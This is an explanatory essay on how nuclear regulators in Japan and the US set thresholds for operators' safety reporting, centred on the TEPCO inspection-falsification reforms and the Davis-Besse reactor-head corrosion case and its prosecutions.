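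Under the new system, operators had to inspect the parts they had previously inspected voluntarily at least every 13 months, check the results against technical standards and keep a record. Ultrasonic testing for cracks became compulsory. An operator that found a crack had to estimate how fast it would grow and assess whether the part would remain strong enough, following the engineering society's code for the details. It also had to keep the results and report them to the regulator.

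The change separated the decision to report a crack from the decision to stop the reactor, which the old standard had joined. The operator now had to report its assessment of a crack even if the part was fit to stay in service. An engineer who thought a crack harmless now had something to gain from showing the government the analysis.

The government also rewrote the reporting criteria for accidents and failures. Operators had reported minor events only because of an administrative notice, and the new criteria made reporting them a legal requirement. A new public body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, reviewed how operators organised their inspections, managed contractors and kept records. Its staff chose items to check at random and without warning. The maximum fine for a company rose to 100 times the fine for an individual. The operators opened an online library of incidents,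 including minor ones.

The operator could still under-grade a crack, because its own engineers did the analysis. If the hypothetical crack deepens by 2 mm a year instead of 1 mm, the shroud has eight years left instead of 16, so a company that wants to avoid a repair has a reason to prefer the lower growth rate. But the regulator received the results and could question them, which it could not do if the operator never reported the crack.

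In 2007 TEPCO reported finding no falsified inspection data from after 2002, which is consistent with a successful reform if the company's search was thorough. But the penalties, the inspections and TEPCO's top management had all changed at about the same time as the fitness-for-service rule, so it is hard to say how much of any improvement in honesty came from the rule.

### Telephone first, then write

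US operators report significant events twice. 10 CFR 50.72 requires them to telephone the NRC within hours, and 10 CFR 50.73 requires a written "licensee event report" within 60 days of discovering the event. The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73* (NUREG-1022), the main handbook on both rules, traces this system to 1983 and partly to the lessons of the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC lengthened several of the deadlines in an October 2000 amendment that took effect in January 2001.

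| Event | Deadline before 2001 | Deadline since |
|---|---|---|
| Operator declares an emergency | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Emergency cooling water enters the reactor in response to a real need | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Operator begins a shutdown that its licence conditions require | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Unplanned emergency shutdown of a running reactor | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Plant or its main safety barriers seriously degraded | 1 or 4 hours | 8 hours |
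| Written report | 30 days | 60 days |

The operator decides whether an event meets one of the criteria. Some criteria require little judgement. Under eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, the current text of 50.73, an operator must report an airborne release if the concentration outside the plant, averaged over an hour, exceeded 20 times a listed limit. It must also report any condition prohibited by its technical specifications, the operating limits attached to its licence. Other criteria require the operator to judge, for example, whether a condition "significantly degraded plant safety" or "could have prevented" a safety system from working.

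In the written report, the operator has to give the cause, any earlier similar events at the plant, the planned repairs and its own assessment of the safety consequences, which is the first account of how serious the event was. The NRC can ask for more information about an unusually complex or significant event.

An operator can also retract a telephone notice if further analysis shows that the event didn't meet the criteria. Operators need this option if they are to telephone before they are certain, but retractions take up time at the plant and at the NRC. The agency reviewed data on submitted and retracted notices before it published a supplement to the handbook in September 2024. The supplement covers degraded plants and unanalysed conditions, and was partly intended to avoid unnecessary notices.

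It does this mainly by defining "discovery". If an operator can readily tell that a barrier is seriously degraded, discovery happens when the problem occurs or comes to light. If the operator can't tell without further evaluation, discovery happens only when an evaluation confirming the problem is complete, so the eight-hour deadline doesn't start while engineers are still evaluating the problem.

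For example, suppose a technician finds a suspicious mark on a pipe weld on a Monday and the analysis takes until Friday of the following week. If the engineers then conclude that the weld is seriously degraded, that Friday counts as the date of discovery, 11 days after the technician saw the mark. This is sensible for an ambiguous finding, since raising an alarm over every mark would be useless. But it also lets the company that would bear the cost of a severe grade influence when the deadline starts. The supplement has no fixed time limit for the analysis. Operators are only supposed to evaluate the problem in a way that matches its possible safety significance.

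### Four findings under the "seriously degraded" clause

Operators must report any event or condition that results in the plant, "including its principal safety barriers, being seriously degraded". The barriers are the metal cladding around the fuel, the vessel and pipes that hold the reactor's cooling water, and the containment. The NRC supplement gives examples that make the clause easier to apply.

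At one plant, radioactivity in the cooling water suggested that 6 to 12 fuel rods had failed. After the reactor shut down, inspectors found pinholes through the cladding of about 300 rods, in 136 of the 157 fuel assemblies. Metal debris from a repair during the previous refuelling had worn the holes. The operator had to report this because the failures were widespread and exceeded the expected number. The supplement has no figure for the expected number, so in a closer case, whether the operator had to report would depend on how many failures it had expected.

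Workers at another plant found six leaking flanges where the control rod drives join the reactor vessel. About half of one section of the ring holding a flange had corroded away, and two of that section's four bolt holes no longer gripped a bolt. The operator had to report this too, because the damaged part did not meet the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code for parts in service. The operator had less room for judgement because an outside body had set the standard.

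The third finding was a false alarm. Tests at a plant in cold shutdown confirmed that four fuel assemblies were leaking and suggested that 12 more were. The operator phoned the NRC after testing the 12 only once. Further tests, and an evaluation with the manufacturer's help, showed that none of the 12 had failed. The odd readings came from radioactive material trapped in deposits on the fuel. The event was not reportable, and under the 2024 definition of discovery the operator would not have had to phone while it was still checking.

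The fourth concerns a steam generator, whose thin tubes carry the reactor's hot water. Suppose an inspector finds a tube so worn that the plant's own programme required workers to plug or repair it, and nobody did. The tube is past an action limit, but it isn't seriously degraded under the supplement if it still meets the plant's criteria for strength and for leakage during an accident. The operator may have to report the missed repair under another rule, such as the one on breaches of its technical specifications.

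Under this clause, a US operator would have had to report a leak-test result like the one TEPCO rigged, because the supplement lists a containment that fails its leak test as an example of a reportable event. The clause is less clear about a cracked core shroud, which TEPCO also hid, because the shroud sits inside the vessel and is not one of the three barriers the supplement names. The operator would have to judge whether the crack seriously degraded the plant as a whole, or left it in a condition that nobody had analysed and significantly reduced safety.

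The supplement also exempts failures caused by "normal and expected wear or degradation" from the clause on seriously degraded plants. The regulation includes that exemption in a different paragraph, on single causes that affect several safety systems, but not in this clause. The supplement gives the example of wear that the operator's maintenance programme identifies as acceptable, so the operator helps to define what it need not report.

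The corroded ring shows how awkward this could become. The leak began because gaskets had deteriorated with age, which sounds like expected wear. The NRC's staff still treated the event as reportable, and an operator presumably would too, given the state of the bolt holes. With milder corrosion, an operator could reasonably argue for or against reporting it.

### What operators stopped reporting in 2001

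The October 2000 amendment extended deadlines and was also meant to spare operators from reporting events of little or no safety significance (NRC, 2000). The NRC received 27 comment letters on its proposal: 24 from operators, two from organisations of utilities and one from a state agency.

The biggest change was that operators no longer had to report when a plant was outside its design basis, broadly the functions and limits its designers had assumed. Travers (2000), in *Rulemaking to Modify the Event Reporting Requirements for Power Reactors*, told the commissioners that this requirement sometimes led to reports about trivial matters. He expected other criteria, including the one on seriously degraded barriers, to cover the important cases.

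The NRC also removed several smaller reporting duties. Operators no longer had to report automatic startups of less important equipment, such as control-room ventilation, or problems that had ended more than three years before anyone discovered them. For example, an operator that learns this year of a crack in a part it scrapped four years ago does not have to report the crack under 50.73. Most commenters wanted a cutoff of two years, but the NRC kept three because its performance indicators covered that period.

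The agency had proposed replacing part of the design-basis duty with a new criterion for degraded components. An operator would have had to report a component whose ability to do its safety job was "significantly degraded" if the same problem could reasonably be expected to affect similar components in the plant. Most commenters objected strongly. They said the criterion was unnecessary because the remaining rules would cover anything important, and that operators would interpret "significantly degraded" in widely different ways. They also said they would have to screen every single-component failure and would end up reporting many events that hardly mattered.

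The NRC described its final version as a modification of the same criterion, but it is a very different test. It covers any single cause, other than normal and expected wear, that could have prevented equipment in two or more safety systems from doing its job.

Suppose a bearing in an emergency pump is so worn that the pump would soon have failed, and the plant has five more pumps of the same design. Under the proposal, the operator would probably have had to report the bearing because the other pumps could have the same problem. Under the final rule, the criterion for shared problems applies only if the cause could have disabled pumps in at least two different systems. It doesn't apply if all six pumps belong to one system, or if the wear is normal and expected. In either case, other criteria might still require a report, but the operator no longer has to report the bearing as a sign of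 a shared weakness.

The commenters' complaint about vagueness was reasonable, but the NRC kept "seriously degraded", which is hardly more precise. Their complaint about burden is also plausible, since staff at a plant write thousands of condition reports a year. But operators already had to evaluate the problems in those reports, so they would have done part of the screening anyway. Operators also stood to save money, and they or their organisations wrote all but one of the letters. Travers did not expect fewer reports to save the NRC meaningful resources, so the change mainly relieved the companies.

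The NRC had proposed to allow eight hours for nearly every telephone report outside an emergency. The state agency, from North Carolina, asked it to keep the four-hour deadline for radioactive releases, contaminated people sent to hospital and events that would lead to a press release, because its radiation officials advised the state's decision-makers and a delay could hold up decisions about public health. The NRC kept four hours for events that involve a press release or a notice to another agency, but it allowed eight hours for a contaminated patient. It also dropped the separate telephone criterion for releases, reasoning that any release large enough to need prompt notice would lead the operator to declare an emergency.

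The NRC did turn down some of the operators' requests. In many boiling water reactors, one high-pressure pump system provides emergency cooling and has no duplicate. Operators asked not to have to report that it was out of service if other systems could do the same job. They argued, among other things, that the NRC counted such reports in a performance indicator, so extra reports would make a plant look worse than it was. The NRC kept the requirement, partly because it wanted the indicator to include those failures.

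This gave operators a reason, besides avoiding paperwork, to grade a borderline failure as not reportable. It doesn't prove that anyone under-reported, and the operators made the argument openly during the rulemaking. But an indicator based on operators' reports can improve either because equipment fails less often or because operators report a smaller share of the failures.

### Proposals since 2018

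Operators have continued to press for fewer notices. In August 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, petitioned the NRC to end immediate notification of all non-emergency events. According to an NRC staff paper on the petition, the institute argued that the notices duplicated information the agency already received and that ending them would add no risk to the public. The commissioners told their staff in 2021 to start work on a new rule, and the 2024 supplement was a quicker way to address some of the same complaints.

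In *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants*, Furstenau (2024) asked the commissioners to approve a draft that would remove telephone notices if they were not important to safety, did not need prompt action from the NRC, or concerned events the agency could track in other ways. According to NRC slides with the same title, operators would no longer have to telephone about a contaminated person taken to hospital or a condition that could have prevented a safety system from working, but they would still have to telephone about an emergency shutdown of a running reactor.

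The draft would have changed only the telephone rule. Operators would still have had to send a written report about a condition that could have disabled a safety system, but the NRC might have received its first formal notice after 60 days instead of eight hours. The delay may matter mainly for problems that the agency's inspectors at the plant do not learn about right away.

In September 2026, the NRC proposed a broader change, an overhaul of its reactor regulations to carry out a presidential order. According to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), the package would update the reporting of nonemergency events and reduce routine reporting and record-keeping. It would also clarify the defect and noncompliance rules in 10 CFR Part 21, which require operators and their suppliers to report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard.

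The rules' effect on records may be as important as their effect on reports, because an inspector can still follow up an unreported problem if a written record of it survives. In the TEPCO case, GE's copies made this possible.

### Thresholds set too low or too high

When the reporting threshold is low, staff spend time writing up trivial matters, and readers may miss an important report among hundreds of dull ones. Engineers who think a rule is silly may also stop taking it seriously, as some apparently did at TEPCO.

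When the reporting threshold is high, the regulator doesn't learn about small events that are informative in bulk. For example, a safety pump may start by mistake because a technician dropped an electrical lead during a test. The event is harmless, and most commenters in 1999 wanted to stop reporting such starts. The NRC kept requiring the reports because each false start also tests whether the pump works, and the agency uses the results to estimate how reliable such equipment is. However, it let operators report most false starts by telephone, within 60 days, instead of in writing.

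Changing a threshold also makes trends harder to interpret. The NRC's case for cutting inspections in 2026 relied partly on a fall of about 60% over 25 years in events that could have led towards an accident. That period starts at about the time the looser reporting rules took effect, and one purpose of the written reports is to help the agency identify such events. Some of the fall could therefore have come from the rule change, though the effect may be small because an event that serious should usually meet one of the remaining criteria. Finding out would take a second set of records that operators don't control, like GE's, because a count of reports leaves out any event that nobody reported.

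Raising the threshold, as the NRC did, reduces the work of reporting, but it doesn't help an engineer who has a finding above the threshold and fears a shutdown. Japan's reform addressed that fear by reducing what an operator stood to lose by reporting. An engineer who is unsure about a crack will probably report it if that means a day of paperwork, but will look hard for reasons to call it a scratch if reporting it means three months without electricity sales. If an AI developer had to pause development after every logged misaligned act, its researchers would have a similar reason to log fewer of them.

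Reports can't be entirely free of consequences, because a regulator sometimes has to close a reactor based on what was reported. A fitness-for-service rule shifts the pressure on operators from deciding whether to report a crack to estimating how fast it will grow.

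## Davis-Besse: corrosion behind readings that were within limits

US rules permit no leakage through a reactor's pressure boundary, meaning the vessel, pipes and fittings that hold in its cooling water. This limit is as strict as Japan's old standard for cracks, and an operator that finds any such leakage must shut down within 36 hours. Davis-Besse, a plant near Toledo, Ohio, nevertheless ran for years while water seeped through the lid of its reactor vessel. Its staff couldn't see the leak, and a much looser limit applied to the readings they could take.

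FirstEnergy, the operator, found the damage on 7 March 2002, about three weeks after shutting the reactor down for inspection and refuelling. Acid in the cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel and left a cavity the size of a pineapple. Only a thin stainless steel lining held back the water. GAO called it the most serious safety issue to face the US commercial nuclear industry since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

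### How the acid got through the steel

Davis-Besse is a pressurised water reactor. Its cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The acid can corrode the carbon steel of the reactor vessel but not the stainless steel that lines it. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles pass through the vessel's 80-ton lid, or vessel head, and the control rods move up and down inside them.

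Some of the nozzles cracked, and water seeped up the narrow gap between the nozzle and the surrounding steel. The NRC's staff expected water escaping at about 600°F to turn to steam at once and leave behind dry white crystals, which do little harm to steel. Some of it did, but as water evaporates, the acid in the remaining liquid becomes stronger and the liquid evaporates more slowly. The gap was six to eight inches long, which gave the acid room to concentrate on its way to the surface. GAO's consultants, three engineering professors, concluded that wet acid had evidently lain against the steel beneath a crust of harmless-looking crystals.

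In industry tests, leaking boric acid corroded carbon steel by up to four inches a year. At that rate, the acid would get through six inches of steel in 18 months. The NRC's inspection team thought the corrosion at Davis-Besse had gone unnoticed for at least four years.

FirstEnergy removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the lid in 2002. It found the cavity only by chance, when one of the cracked nozzles moved, according to Judge Gibbons (2010) in the appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Geisen*, one of the criminal cases that followed. Gibbons put the number of cracked nozzles at five, while GAO counted three. The exposed lining was between 0.24 and 0.38 inches thick and was not designed to hold pressure. It had bulged slightly and begun to crack. If it had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably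 have melted.

Estimates of how close the lining was to bursting varied widely. A study for FirstEnergy calculated that it could withstand more than 5,000 pounds per square inch, over twice the operating pressure of 2,185. Oak Ridge National Laboratory then cut a similar cavity into a spare lid and ran two tests, in which the lining burst at 2,000 and at 2,700. In May 2004 the NRC estimated that the reactor could have run for another two to 13 months before the lid failed. The agency warned that this estimate was uncertain because it knew little about how fast the cracks and corrosion were growing.

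### One leak, two limits

The zero limit applied only to leaks through the boundary itself. Davis-Besse was allowed to lose up to 10 gallons a minute from known sources, including worn seals and bolted joints, and up to 1 gallon a minute from unknown sources. If leakage from unknown sources exceeded that limit, FirstEnergy had to trace the leak and fix it.

Staff could not directly measure leakage from unknown sources. They estimated how much water the system should contain, compared that with how much it did contain, and subtracted the leaks they knew about. The method was so imprecise that on some days the result was negative.

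| Period | Leakage from unknown sources (gallons a minute) | Share of the 1-gallon limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 to mid-1998 | About 0.06 or less | 6% or less |
| From mid-1998 until the repair in mid-1999 | Up to 0.8 | Up to 80% |
| After the repair | 0.15 to 0.25 | 15% to 25% |

A faulty relief valve caused most of the rise in leakage in 1998. FirstEnergy repaired it during a shutdown in mid-1999, and an NRC inspection report concluded that the company's efforts to reduce the leakage had been effective. Leakage had fallen from 0.8 gallons a minute, but it was still at least two and a half times as high as before 1998, and nobody had explained the difference. The NRC knew this but did not pursue it, because the reading was well below the limit of 1 gallon a minute.

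Water coming through the lid should have fallen under the zero limit, but until somebody located the leak, it counted toward the total from unknown sources. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, or 36 gallons a day. That was a fortieth of the limit for unknown sources, but it would have required a shutdown if anyone had known where it came from.

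Watching the trend more closely might not have been enough. After the repair, leakage was 0.09 to 0.19 gallons a minute higher than before 1998, several times the estimated 0.025 gallons a minute from that nozzle. Most of the extra water therefore probably came from somewhere else, and daily swings in the leakage estimate could easily hide a leak as small as the nozzle's. The trend was a good reason to search for a leak, but only an inspection could determine which limit applied.

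Workers could inspect the lid only when the reactor was shut down, normally every two years. They pushed a camera through 18 openings near the base of the lid, each five inches by seven, into a space that narrowed to two inches at the top. They couldn't see the very top of the lid or the nozzles there. After the 1996 inspection, engineer Prasoon Goyal suggested cutting access doors, and he later noted that Davis-Besse was the only reactor of its make without them. GAO reported that FirstEnergy had put off such changes for more than a decade, mainly because of the cost.

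### Clogged filters and green ratings

The plant's staff had other evidence of a leak. Before 1998, the containment building's air coolers seldom needed cleaning. Between late 1998 and May 2001, staff had to clean boric acid out of them 28 times, about once a month. They did not clean the coolers again until the shutdown in February 2002, when they removed 15 five-gallon buckets of boric acid.

The radiation monitors that sampled the building's air had filters that normally lasted a month. Between 1998 and 2002, boric acid clogged the monitors and disabled them hundreds of times. In 1999 the filters also began to collect fine particles of rust, which suggested that steel was corroding somewhere. NRC inspectors wrote about this in their reports that summer and autumn, praised FirstEnergy's attempts to find the cause, and called the problem a "distraction to plant personnel".

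In their reports on the 1996, 1998 and 2000 inspections, engineers at the plant blamed the boric acid deposits on leaking flanges, the bolted joints above the lid. The explanation was partly right, since the flanges had a history of leaking, but it also made each new deposit look like more of a familiar problem.

By 2000 there was so much boric acid on the lid that the camera wouldn't fit through five of the openings. Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer in charge of cleaning, had workers spray hot water and break off lumps with bars. He placed a hold on the lid so the plant could not restart until somebody dealt with the deposits. David Geisen, an engineering manager, lifted the hold, stating that workers would remove all the boric acid before the restart. They did not, but according to GAO, work orders and later company reports recorded the job as done.

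A FirstEnergy official said he had shown one of the NRC's two resident inspectors photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the lid that year. The inspector did not remember seeing them, but said he would not have thought them significant and would have assumed the company would clean the lid. The other inspector said much the same.

The NRC's colour grades date from April 2000, when it introduced its Reactor Oversight Process. They are based on inspections and on figures that operators submit, including one for coolant leakage. Davis-Besse received only green grades until FirstEnergy found the cavity. In February 2003, the agency's regional office graded the problem red.

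The new system also limited inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance. Because the leakage was below the limit, NRC reports stopped mentioning the leaks, boric acid and rust that they had described in 1999. The commissioners raised the threshold for including issues in these reports again in 2026.

The NRC had regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer even before the green ratings began, and it paid less attention to good performers. Fewer inspections were likely to find fewer problems, so the rating was hard to disprove. The regional office was also short of staff and was concentrating on plants with known difficulties. In 1999 the agency cited Davis-Besse for weaknesses in its programme against boric acid corrosion, after acid corroded several bolts on a valve. In 2000 it dropped its procedure for inspecting operators' boric acid programmes, a procedure inspectors had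 rarely had time to use.

### Autumn 2001: the case for waiting

In spring 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around several nozzles. These worried engineers more than the lengthwise cracks found earlier at similar plants, because a nozzle cracked most of the way around could snap and shoot out of the lid. On 3 August the NRC issued a bulletin asking operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. All the operators of the most susceptible reactors sent plans to meet that deadline, except those of Davis-Besse and one reactor at the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan.

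FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next refuelling, in spring 2002. Shutting down early would waste fuel, and a company director later testified that the consequences would have been "quite severe". To wait, the company had to argue that the nozzles would hold until then.

FirstEnergy argued from the 1996 inspection that if the nozzles had no leaks in May 1996, any crack must have started after that. It calculated that a crack would take at least seven and a half years to grow beyond a safe size, so the reactor would be safe until late 2003. This argument applied only to nozzles that somebody had seen in 1996.

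The company's figures for earlier inspections changed as it drafted its first letter to the NRC. Siemaszko wrote that staff had inspected 95% of the nozzles in 2000. When Goyal questioned this, Siemaszko changed it to a "majority". A contractor asked what that meant, and he said 90%. Goyal objected again, because boric acid had blocked the view. In October 2001 FirstEnergy sent the NRC a table covering every nozzle in three inspections. At the later criminal trial, an expert witness for the government made his own count from the videotapes.

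| Inspection | Nozzles FirstEnergy said it had viewed (of 69) | Nozzles visible on tape | Nozzles visible clearly enough for the examination the NRC wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 65 | 51 | 28 |
| 1998 | 50 | 43 | 18 |
| 2000 | 45 | 23 | 5 |

FirstEnergy had written only that it "viewed" the nozzles, so the fairer comparison is with the middle column of counts. Even so, its figure for 2000 was almost double the number of nozzles the expert could see. The last column mattered more for safety because, if staff had properly examined only 28 nozzles in 1996, the company had no starting date for cracks in the other 41.

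The NRC was still not convinced. On 30 October FirstEnergy sent it photographs from the inspections. Geisen's captions called them "representative", but they showed much less boric acid than there was. On 8 November he played excerpts from the tapes to NRC staff. One staff member, Allen Hiser, later testified that Geisen had skipped the parts of the 1996 tape with large deposits and had not played the 2000 tape, saying that it was "even worse". Geisen testified that he had shown all of the 1996 tape.

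By then the NRC had strong indirect evidence of a leak. All six other reactors by the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles. FirstEnergy estimated in its own evaluation that one to nine nozzles at Davis-Besse were leaking, and one of its managers agreed that cracks and leaks were likely. Since the limit was zero, a single leak would have required a shutdown.

But the agency decided it needed direct proof, which it could get only by shutting the reactor down to inspect it. GAO called this a Catch-22. The staff instead drafted a shutdown order on the grounds that a hazardous condition might exist. They had no guidance for such an order, so they applied the five safety principles that the NRC used for licence changes. In September they had concluded that Davis-Besse failed four of the five.

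At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the order had gone to the commissioners and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February 2002 instead of at the end of March. It also offered to run the reactor at 598°F instead of 605°F and to name an operator who would start emergency cooling after an accident. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing". Staff did think the operator would reduce the risk significantly, but after approving the delay they learned that the operator would also have other duties.

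On 28 November Brian Sheron, the NRC manager in charge of the decision, asked his staff whether they could accept the February date. Three objected. He then asked whether anyone thought the plant was unsafe to run until then, and nobody did. The NRC accepted the offer within days.

The second question was much harder to answer yes to because that required evidence of danger. An engineer could object in response to the first question because FirstEnergy had not shown the plant to be safe. Sheron may only have wanted to know how serious the objections were, but the change moved the burden of proof from the operator to the NRC's own staff, who had not seen the nozzles.

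The NRC's inspector general concluded in 2002 that the agency had made the decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC disputed this. GAO found nothing in the agency's records to support or refute the conclusion, partly because the NRC had kept no record of its key meetings.

### A risk estimate without corrosion

The NRC also estimated the risk of waiting. It considered one kind of accident, in which a cracked nozzle shoots out of the lid and cooling water escapes through the hole. The staff multiplied their own estimate of the chance of that happening in a year by FirstEnergy's figure for the chance that it would damage the core.

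| Step | FirstEnergy's estimate | NRC's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year that a nozzle breaks loose | 0.00258 (1 in 390) | 0.02 (1 in 50) |
| Chance of core damage if it does | 0.0027 (1 in 370) | 0.0027 (1 in 370) |
| Added chance of core damage per year | 0.000007 (1 in 143,000) | 0.000054 (1 in 18,500) |

The delay from 31 December to 16 February was about 0.13 of a year. Multiplying by that gives an added risk of 0.000007, or about 1 in 143,000, for the whole delay. The NRC rounded this down to 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000.

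The estimate of 1 in 50, or 0.02 a year, was also lower than the staff's first calculation of 0.034. A staff member had reduced it to reflect a "best estimate", and GAO's consultants could get no fuller explanation. Without the reduction and the rounding, the risk for the delay would have been about 1 in 84,000, more than twice the figure the NRC used.

Even the lower figure was too high under the NRC's guidelines. The agency would generally refuse a licence change that added 1 in 100,000 or more to a plant's yearly chance of core damage. The NRC's estimate for Davis-Besse was more than five times that limit. FirstEnergy's estimate would have fallen below it, in a range where the NRC might approve a change after further analysis.

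NRC officials defended the decision on the grounds that the risk would last only seven weeks and that the agency had allowed much higher risks at other plants. They later argued that the agency should average the risk over a full year, counting it as zero outside those seven weeks. The consultants called this unusual and inconsistent with the guideline. A short exposure is less dangerous than a long one, but the NRC had separate guidance for relaxing a plant's operating limits that took duration into account. Under that guidance, an added risk of more than 1 in 2 million was unacceptable, and the figure for Davis-Besse was ten times that.

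The consultants' main criticism was that the calculation left out corrosion. The calculation covered cracks running around a nozzle, which could make it break off, but the cavity probably came mainly from lengthwise cracks, which are less likely to break a nozzle but still let water out. FirstEnergy's analysis also excluded the four nozzles at the centre of the lid as not susceptible to cracks running around them. In 2002, inspectors found cracks right through the walls of three central nozzles.

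The NRC did not calculate how uncertain its estimate was, either. The consultants thought the uncertainty would have been large enough to make the estimate of questionable value, and that a proper analysis including corrosion would have pointed clearly to a prompt shutdown. GAO was more cautious, criticizing how the NRC had reached its decision but not "necessarily question[ing]" the decision itself, because the NRC had limited information and no accident happened. That seems fair regarding corrosion, since nobody knew about the cavity in November 2001. But the estimate exceeded the guidelines even without corrosion, and the staff knew that figure when they approved the delay.

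### The prosecutions

Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years, until March 2004. GAO put the cost of the shutdown and restart preparations at about $640 million. The Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006) gives a figure of $605 million, which includes a new lid and replacement electricity.

In January 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million, and prosecutors deferred criminal charges in return. According to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the company admitted the government could prove that employees acting on its behalf had knowingly made false representations. The payment included more than $23 million in fines and $4.3 million for community projects, according to EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC*. Prosecutors said they deferred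 the charges because the company's culture had changed.

The NRC had separately fined the company $5.45 million, which NRC (2006) called the largest fine in its history. Together the two penalties came to about a twentieth of what the shutdown cost. In purely financial terms, the company would therefore have had far more reason to fear the corrosion than the punishment for misleading the NRC, if anyone there had known about the corrosion.

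A grand jury indicted Geisen, Siemaszko and Rodney Cook, the contractor who had coordinated the letters. Goyal and three other employees signed agreements of their own to avoid prosecution. Geisen and Cook stood trial together in October 2007. The jury acquitted Cook and convicted Geisen on three of five counts, one for concealing facts about the lid and its inspections and two for false statements in the two letters of 30 October.

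Geisen received three years' probation, a $7,500 fine and 200 hours of community service. He also served four months of home confinement, according to the Justice Department's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). In August 2008 a separate jury convicted Siemaszko on three of five counts, as Claims Journal (2008) reported.

### Knowledge, carelessness and deliberate ignorance

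Geisen admitted at his trial that statements he had sent to the NRC were false, so the dispute was over what he had known. Under the law on false statements to federal agencies, the government had to prove that he knew the statements were untrue and intended to deceive. He said he had relied in good faith on engineers with first-hand knowledge.

The evidence against Geisen was largely circumstantial. Goyal had sent him emails about the condition of the lid. In June 2001 Geisen had approved a memorandum acknowledging that boric acid had obstructed the 2000 inspection. An investigator testified that Geisen told him in 2002 that he had watched the inspection tapes in August 2001, before the letters went out. Geisen denied having reviewed the tapes by the time he wrote the captions.

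One caption concerned a pile of boric acid left on the lid in 1996. Geisen wrote that staff had "verified" that it was not wet and so posed no threat of corrosion. He testified that this came from a conversation in which Siemaszko recalled what somebody else had said. He had earlier told investigators that a different engineer had supplied the information, but that engineer testified that Geisen had never consulted him. Geisen had very little basis for writing "verified", whether or not he knew the statement was false.

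The trial judge gave the jury two ways to find that Geisen knew the statements were false. Jurors could decide that he actually knew, or that he was aware of a high probability of this and deliberately avoided finding out. The judge added that "carelessness, or negligence, or foolishness" was not enough. A manager who avoided the tapes because he strongly suspected that the nozzle count was wrong would therefore be guilty, but an engineer who merely miscounted the nozzles would not.

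The line is hard to draw in practice, because both people may leave the same tape unwatched. The trial judge called it "a close case". On 15 July 2010 the appeals court upheld Geisen's conviction, finding enough evidence of both actual knowledge and deliberate ignorance. One of its three judges would have ordered a new trial because four government witnesses had told the jury about their negotiations to avoid prosecution, but Geisen was not allowed to say that he had turned down a similar offer. The court rejected Siemaszko's appeal the same day.

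Geisen then went to the Supreme Court. In a reply brief published by NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, his lawyers argued that courts applied the doctrine of deliberate ignorance inconsistently. They warned that it could catch thousands of middle managers who deal with government officials every day. Katyal, Moreno and Smeltzer (2010) defended the instruction in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, arguing that there was evidence Geisen knew of a high probability that the information was false. His lawyers' warning has some force, since most managers sign documents they haven't fully checked. But without the doctrine, a manager could escape liability by arranging not to be told.

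Geisen also fought a separate case before an NRC hearing board. NRC staff wanted the board to treat his criminal conviction as settling the matter, according to their filings. The board ruled in August 2009, and within a month the staff asked the commissioners to review the decision, so the staff had presumably lost on at least one important point. Geisen's lawyers told the Supreme Court that the NRC itself had contradicted the government's central premise.

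The jury and the board could both have been right. If the board asked only whether Geisen actually knew the statements were false, it could have found that he didn't, while a jury could have convicted him on the same evidence for choosing not to find out. The difference matters when people grade their own company's findings, because the easiest way to avoid an unwelcome result is not to look for it.

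### False letters and an honest mistake

In the letters from autumn 2001, FirstEnergy made false statements about the inspections, overstating how many nozzles staff had seen and how well they had cleaned the lid. Geisen and Siemaszko concealed how little the company knew about the top of its reactor. The courts did not find that anyone at the plant knew about the cavity.

The letters were also incomplete. The photographs did not show the worst deposits, and the company said little in its first letter about how much of the view boric acid had blocked, although the NRC had specifically asked about obstacles. The records from 2000 are harder to classify. The entry saying that workers had finished cleaning the lid was untrue, but whoever wrote it may have believed it.

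Almost everyone misread the corrosion. FirstEnergy's engineers blamed the flanges, and NRC inspectors accepted that explanation and saw no danger in the rust. The inspectors would not have had to pay for a repair, so self-interest can't explain their mistake, although it may well have made FirstEnergy slower to question its own.

The evidence allowed a more serious reading. The NRC had known since at least 1979 that boric acid could damage reactor parts, and in 1987 two operators found significant corrosion on their reactor lids. France began requiring extensive nozzle inspections, and operators there started replacing lids when they found signs of cracks. Japan replaced the lids it considered most vulnerable before anyone had found a crack in them.

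In December 1994, an internal NRC memo described how water leaking through a cracked nozzle could corrode the vessel head, as later happened at Davis-Besse. Some analyses suggested that the damage would take at least six to nine years to threaten the head's strength, so the agency decided that cracking was not a short-term problem. Almost seven years later, NRC staff estimated the risk at Davis-Besse without considering corrosion.

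The NRC said in its defence that it must rely on operators' information. GAO answered that the agency had chosen to rely on what FirstEnergy told it. The NRC had known about several warning signs for years and could have asked for more information about the lid. GAO's argument is persuasive for the years before 2001, when NRC inspectors saw much of the same evidence as the plant's staff and drew the same conclusion. The NRC's defence is stronger for autumn 2001, when it repeatedly asked for information and received false answers.

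Even then, Hiser had heard that the 2000 tape was worse than the one he was watching. He said he did not see the full extent of the deposits until the 2002 investigation.

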